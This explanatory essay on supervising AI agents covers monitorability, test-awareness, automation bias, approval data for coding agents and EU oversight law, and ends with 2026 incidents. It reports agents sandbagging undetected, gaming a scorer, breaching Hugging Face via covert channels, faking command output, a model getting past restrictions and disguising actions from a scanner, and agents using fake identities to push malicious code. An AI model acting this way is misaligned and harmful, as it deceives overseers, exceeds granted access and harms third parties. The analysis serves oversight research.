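When testers asked Astra to underperform without being caught, monitors failed to detect the underperformance. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

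The size of that category is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any working, Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems than earlier OpenAI models could. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. The institute also didn't have time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good news only if the monitors are equally good at catching both models. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

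flags = misbehaviour × detection rate.

If the detection rate fell from 90% to 45%, the number of flags would halve even if the misbehaviour stayed the same. Monitors that read a model's actions as well as its reasoning should be less affected, because deleting a file leaves a record whatever the model wrote beforehand. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* says that these combined monitors still work reliably. But according to the model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack, Astra had "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths, and full-context monitors read both actions and reasoning. Astra probably does misbehave less often, but the flags alone can't show by how much.

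Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. OpenAI attributes it to the model's greater intelligence, not to changes in its architecture. Critics point to recurrent depth, a design that runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the outlook may be worse, because companies could agree to avoid a design but are unlikely to stop making models more capable.

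### Awareness of being tested

An assistant that wants approval has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking. Staged tests therefore say less about ordinary use if the model can recognise them. Suppose that the supervisor runs 100 staged tests instead of investigating past cases, and 2% of them would separate the two assistants if the approval-seeker took them for real work. If it recognises nine out of ten of those and behaves well, only 0.2% still separate the two, and the chance of missing all of them is

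0.998^100 ≈ 0.82.

If she starts from even odds, 100 clean tests now lower the probability that she has the approval-seeker to only 45%, whereas 100 clean audits lowered it to 12%.

Models recognise tests, and this changes their behaviour. In September 2025, the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, models did this much less often in tests, but they also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness partly caused the improvement. The test results are therefore uncertain evidence of how much the training reduced secret rule-breaking in real use.

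Gurnee and colleagues used their lens to test this. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In 71% of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the activity associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

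If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 180 trials, the upper limit is about 1.7%. The rate without test-awareness was four times higher than this limit. The limit applies only to the conditions sampled, and the model usually suspected a test in those 180 trials.

The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real use either. Suppressing part of a model's activity is unnatural and could have other effects, and the scenario was still extreme. The model also refused in 167 of the 180 altered runs, usually saying that blackmail is wrong. Its good behaviour in the original test came partly from recognising the test and partly from a tendency to refuse blackmail even when that recognition was suppressed.

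This concern is greater with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another critical post on LessWrong, calculates from OpenAI's figures that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 97.6% of runs of one test that tempted it to misbehave. These measurements count only the reasoning a model writes down. If Astra writes less about being graded than Sol did, it may be thinking about it less or just mentioning it less, and researchers can't tell which from the chain of thought.

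### Trusting a system because of its record

People trust many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argue that a reliable computer simulation can justify belief in its results even if the simulation is essentially opaque. One could similarly argue that an AI system that has done its job well ten thousand times can be trusted even if no one knows its goals.

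For many systems this is right. By the same rule of thumb, a spelling checker that makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 documents probably makes them in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and we don't need a theory of its goals to conclude this. The inference works if the tested documents resemble the ones it will check later, and if people would have noticed a serious mistake. It also helps that a spelling checker doesn't make fewer mistakes because someone is watching. Similarly, aspirin can't act differently because it is being tested in a clinical trial.

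The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is excellent for spelling. An agent that mistakenly deleted a company's records at that rate would be expected to do so about ten times in 10,000 tasks.

A long record can also lack the cases that would reveal a system's goal, as the CoinRun agent's training record did. The approval-seeking assistant could similarly have years of excellent reviews. OpenAI says more generally, in a correction to Astra's system card, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

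A system's record of good behaviour stops being a reliable guide when a change affects something that behaviour depended on. If the system seeks its supervisor's approval, a new office or a new client probably doesn't matter much, but permission to spend money without review does, because the supervisor no longer sees everything. A new version of the model may also have different goals, even if it has the same name and does the old tasks just as well.

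People usually make these changes because the agent has a good record. Experienced users of Claude Code review fewer individual actions, which is reasonable after many sessions without trouble. But their confidence comes from sessions they were checking, and they now rely on it in sessions they check less. To find out whether the old record still applies, a supervisor has to keep investigating some cases at random after she has relaxed her control, and the agent must not be able to tell which ones.

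## Studies of people who supervise automated systems

### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers had to decide how closely people should watch reliable machines long before anyone built an AI agent. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affected operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who considered operators unreliable tried to automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators kept the tasks that the designers didn't know how to automate, and also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it went wrong.

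Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output by hand, she makes a few well-judged adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

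An operator who takes over in an emergency may also not know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would never get that practice. Something similar could happen to programmers, because many of those who now review an agent's code learned to judge code by writing it themselves, and later reviewers may not.

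Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

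The most serious problem is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the controller processes more factors than she can, and does so faster, she can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to pick out the bad ones.

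That claim is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. The claim applies better to judgments that can't be checked quickly, such as whether a change to a large program will cause trouble next year.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can contain it. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if that is less efficient. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific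 responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

### Automation bias

The operators Bainbridge describes stop paying attention because nothing happens. People with automation bias defer to the machine even if they are paying attention. This leads to errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow its advice although other information shows that it is wrong.

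*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while the others had only the instruments. Participants with the computer missed events that it didn't point out, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and their accurate instruments. The group without the computer did better on the monitoring task, which shows that the errors didn't come simply from a difficult task or careless participants.

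Warning people about automation bias may not be enough to remove it. Ben Green reviewed the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and reported that the bias persists after training.

People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge described an experiment from 1980 in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made every decision, and checking the computer added to their work. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical could therefore replace one kind of error with the other. They can improve the outcome only if they can tell when the machine is wrong.

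### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The 106 experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which the researchers put on a common scale called Hedges' g. Leaving aside a small correction for sample size, this is

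g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

A g of 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the combination is compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better partner, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
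| The better partner, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better partner, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better partner, creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either. The combination also showed an average gain on creative tasks, but there were only 34 such comparisons, and the gain could be due to chance.

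Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's own accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

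A rough calculation supports this. If the person's errors and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on

1 − 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 88%

of the hotel reviews and 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 ≈ 95% of the birds. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would reach those scores. With the birds, people came within five percentage points of that limit. With the reviews they were 19 points short, and would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

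This is bad news for supervising AI that is better than its supervisors. AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and improving that isn't the only reason to have a supervisor. A supervisor could make many small decisions slightly worse and still be worth having if she prevented one disaster. The result also doesn't show that every way of working together fails. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and then a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Those experiments showed a small average gain, but there were far too few results to be sure of it.

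The results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation, so a company can't use the average of −0.23 to predict how well its own reviewers will do.

### Explanations and trust

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations of the AI's answers nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. One might expect explanations to help if supervisors do badly because they can't tell when the machine is wrong.

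An average like this can conceal an effect that matters to supervisors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. When the reviewer rejects its answer and works out her own, she is right half the time. Explanations make her more willing to accept its answers, whether or not they are right:

| | Right answers she accepts (of 80) | Wrong answers she rejects (of 20) | Final answers that are right (of 100) |
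|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 75 |
| With explanations | 72 | 5 | 78.5 |

Her overall accuracy rises because she overrules fewer good answers, but she now catches half as many bad ones. The explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, but not to someone who had hired her to catch errors.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. But participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

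A reader can check sources and contradictions, but a fluent explanation may only make her more inclined to believe. This also suggests that explanations are of limited use against hidden goals, because a contradiction may expose a careless error, but an agent that wanted approval would have good reason to keep its explanation consistent.

### The arithmetic of approval

Now consider a reviewer who has to approve everything an agent does. It makes 1,000 requests a day, of which one is harmful. She catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. On an average day, she makes

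999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false blocks

and 0.6 correct ones. The share of her blocks that are right is therefore

0.6 / (0.6 + 20) ≈ 3%.

From the reviewer's point of view, blocking a request is nearly always a mistake. Her colleagues complain about the 20 false blocks, and she may never learn that one of her other blocks prevented a disaster. Her natural response would be to block less. Suppose this halves both of her rates, so that she catches 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Complaints fall by half and the share of her blocks that are right stays at 3%, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 0.4 to 0.7 a day.

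Review at the original rates is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping one harmful request outweighs the harm of about 33 false blocks plus the time the reviewer spends reading. It is probably worthwhile if the harmful request would delete a company's records, but probably not if it would misname a file. In an eight-hour day, she has only 29 seconds for each request.

She would do better if she had less to read. Suppose an automatic filter passes her only the 50 most suspicious requests each day, and these include the harmful one on nine days out of ten. With more than nine minutes for each request, she might catch 80% of the harmful ones that reach her, or 0.72 a day. Even if she wrongly blocked 10% of the harmless ones because they look more suspicious, that would be only about five a day. She would stop more harm than before, with a quarter of the complaints. But on one day in ten, she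 would never see the harmful request because the filter had missed it.

All of these figures hold only if her error rates don't depend on the agent. An agent with a goal of its own could choose requests that she is likely to approve. Wen and colleagues found that a system trained with human raters can get better at passing human checks without being right more often.

### How people supervise coding agents

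Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how people handle such approvals. Anthropic is measuring its own product and benefits commercially if people let the agent do more, but its usage figures are among the most detailed available.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* measures the shift from approving actions to watching the agent. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves,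 so not all interruptions were attempts to stop a mistake.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers this a useful form of oversight but cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. As in the off-switch game, an agent that is confidently wrong, or that pursues something its user would object to, has little reason to ask.

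Anthropic also looked at about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built with its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, where checks may be most useful and approving every step may be least practical. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

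In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that most individual and small-team users no longer have to approve each action. An automatic check now reviews the actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says it made the change because manual approval had become a habit. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work.

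An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people approve requests without reading them. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The difference between the approval rates for requests and plans is more informative, but it may only mean that plans more often contain something to disagree with. A user can compare a plan with what she wants, but a single command may mean little to her out of context.

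Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have expected. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

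Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped, which shows what a person would add to the automatic check. The testers stopped only six commands that the check had missed, so using both would have caught

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

instead of 89.0%. If the testers had been as good at catching those 116 missed commands as they were at catching the rest, they would have stopped about 17. The commands that got past the machine were apparently harder for people too.

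The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked no loss, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. The high catch rate also doesn't show which kind of review is better overall, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but judging that requires knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

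Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

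Even so, an imperfect automatic check may be safer than what users were doing. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a certain type of command, so comparing the check with a careful person who reads every request would be misleading. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

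### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

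- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of their own tendency towards automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both. The benefit shrinks if both find the same faces hard to tell apart, or if one trusts the other's judgment.

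Article 14 is mainly about the system's design. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The delay covers both articles because it applies to all of the Act's first three sections on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

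### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by letting a government point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system or deciding not to use it.

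Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly marks many honest claimants as fraudsters. The office might have rejected it as too unreliable to decide alone, but the purchase looks safe because a caseworker will confirm each decision. If she approves nearly everything, claimants are no better off than if the software had decided alone, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible. The supplier can say that its software only made recommendations, and the office can blame the caseworker, who may have had neither the time nor the information to disagree. Green, quoted in a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), observes that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

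Defenders of oversight can reply that this is an argument against bad supervision. The caseworker may catch many of the software's mistakes if she has fewer cases, the claimant's full file, practice with known errors and the authority to overrule the software without justifying herself to a manager. The bird experiment shows that people can improve on a machine when they know the task well. Article 26 covers much of this by requiring that supervisors have competence, training, authority and support.

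The reply is right that supervision can work, but it doesn't show that any particular arrangement does. Training has a poor record of reducing automation bias, and the authority to overrule decisions doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell which ones to overrule. Green's proposal also allows for effective supervision. He would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed human oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. He and the defenders therefore disagree largely about whether oversight should count as a safeguard before anyone has tested it. The evidence, from Skitka's participants to Anthropic's testers, supports Green on that point.

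*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which ineffective oversight may pass, with experiments that measure whether oversight works but require far more resources. Claude Code's permission requests would have done well on a checklist, because users could see each command before it ran, reject it or stop the agent at any time. The researchers had to slip in a dangerous command to discover that most testers would approve it.

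## Incidents with AI agents in 2026 and surveys of what people fear

Anthropic could count how many testers approved a dangerous command because it had planted the command itself. In several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet, and the people in charge had to notice these actions without knowing what to look for. Investigators have documented three of these cases in some detail, which helps to show whether the agents had a strange goal, pursued an ordinary goal by means nobody foresaw, or behaved differently from one run to the next.

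### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

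The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a specified weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. The instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its products, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

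Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because no attack through the specified weakness can reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but on 8 July one of them found a way to leave messages for the others. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They used other people's login credentials, ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

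Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flags, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using one, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags.

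The agents seem to have pursued an ordinary objective, a passing mark, by unforeseen means. This is also a case of reward hacking. A supervisor who knew that the agents wanted to pass could have predicted that those with impossible tasks would try to cheat. She would also have had to know about their mistaken belief to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. An AI model classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. When it chose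 one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for 30%. METR's staff had no time to check these classifications carefully.

Either kind of information would have helped an agent pass, so the disagreement hardly affects what goal we should attribute to the agents. It matters more for prevention because, if METR is right, removing every solution from Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for attacking it.

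The transcripts that METR read show that agents often knew they were exceeding their task, although Fortune suggested in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and may well be right that damage wasn't the aim. But these agents could recognise a limit without being moved to respect it, which is the distinction Dung drew between moral ability and moral motivation.

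Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this, even if it had nothing to lose. OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of collaborating through improvised channels came from training in which they worked together using an official tool. If so, they may have acquired a motive to help other agents that nobody intended them to have in this setting. That motive is much less extreme than wanting only to make paperclips, but it is the closest thing in this case to an unexpected final goal.

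The agents also weren't entirely consistent. One called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, although the agents were already using a system they had hacked. Such objections rarely made much difference. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

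OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack, as did attempts to probe parts of the environment unrelated to the task. This fits the view that a system gets its goals from training and not from its level of ability, though it doesn't prove that these rewards caused the attack.

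In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave a model the software and standing instructions that the company uses in its products, and the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100. The software may have limited what the model could do as well as what it tried to do, so the figure doesn't measure a change in motive alone.

### The warnings people had

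OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, a team inside the company saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. More warnings followed:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
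| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

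By 19 July the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, though not because OpenAI's supervisors had ended it. A large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some signs and failed to act on others. The response to the 27 June alert is the more instructive failure, because the responders correctly worked out what was happening and still let the test run. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert that reports hacking is weak evidence of a problem unless someone also checks whether they are hacking the right target. OpenAI adds that when testing resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the message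 board was.

The agents wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought, so opacity wasn't the main problem. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of these behaviours after seeing them, and the same monitor might do worse on a different kind of attack.

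A supervisor couldn't have counted on the agents to report each other. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to. The transcripts weren't wholly trustworthy either. In at least 96 of about 1,300 (7%), agents had faked the output of some of their own commands. These were small tests of a method for deceiving the automatic scorer, and METR saw very little reasoning about deceiving people. But people who investigate incidents rely on the same transcripts, so the method could fool them too.

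### The model that posted in the wrong place

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published an account of another problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that OpenAI's staff had been using internally. The model can work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics.

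In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules required public submission on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have stopped it, where earlier models had given up.

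OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries credit it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but it shows that a supervisor can't do much about a disclosure after it happens.

Nothing here suggests a strange goal. The model had two conflicting instructions and obeyed the wrong one. It may have lost track of the instruction about Slack, since OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because an hour of blocked attempts was itself a sign that the model wasn't supposed to post publicly. A reminder would help if the model had forgotten the instruction, but not if it treats restrictions as obstacles.

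In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions and continued. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Anyone who read those comments could have stopped it, but a control that checked each action separately did not detect a problem.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

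The third case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do online.

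*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. According to the AI Security Institute's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), the activity took place on 25–28 July, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Staff detected unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. They began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days.

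The objective again seems ordinary, since a compromised project might have helped an agent solve its challenge. The means were more troubling than in the other two cases because they involved deceiving a particular person. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe.

Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the institute's 122 runs of two challenges (8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%). The agents in the other 112 runs had much the same freedom and took no such action. Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence is here just the share of runs without misbehaviour. It would be 0.92 for the institute's runs and 0.1 or less for the 533 agents that were already in contact before the attack on Hugging Face. Yet agents in both groups seem to have been doing whatever might complete a task, so the measure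 is no better a guide to motive here than it was for the imagined agent that sabotages one run in a hundred. The Hugging Face agents also influenced each other, so their decisions weren't independent.

### Why such reports can't give rates or settle motives

The 8.2% is closer to a rate than any figure in the other two cases, because the institute also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. But it averages over different models and two challenges, under conditions that few users would create. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell which company's model misbehaves more often without knowing how many runs each model had and how many of the 17 actions came from the same run.

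In the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. About 700 joined, which is 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, only 3.5% took part. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, because most of the others may never have found the message board. Neither figure can be used to predict what an agent will do in an office.

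People also learn of an incident only if somebody notices it and publishes it, so a company that monitors its agents closely and reports honestly will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

Motives are hard to establish for other reasons. METR inferred them mainly from chains of thought, which can leave out whatever influenced a decision. METR had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled METR. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the published report. METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

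According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR's August investigation covered neither. The first question matters most for working out what an agent's goal is, because an agent that wants to pass a test and one that enjoys breaking into things might behave identically until someone gives them a test they can pass honestly.

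### What the companies changed

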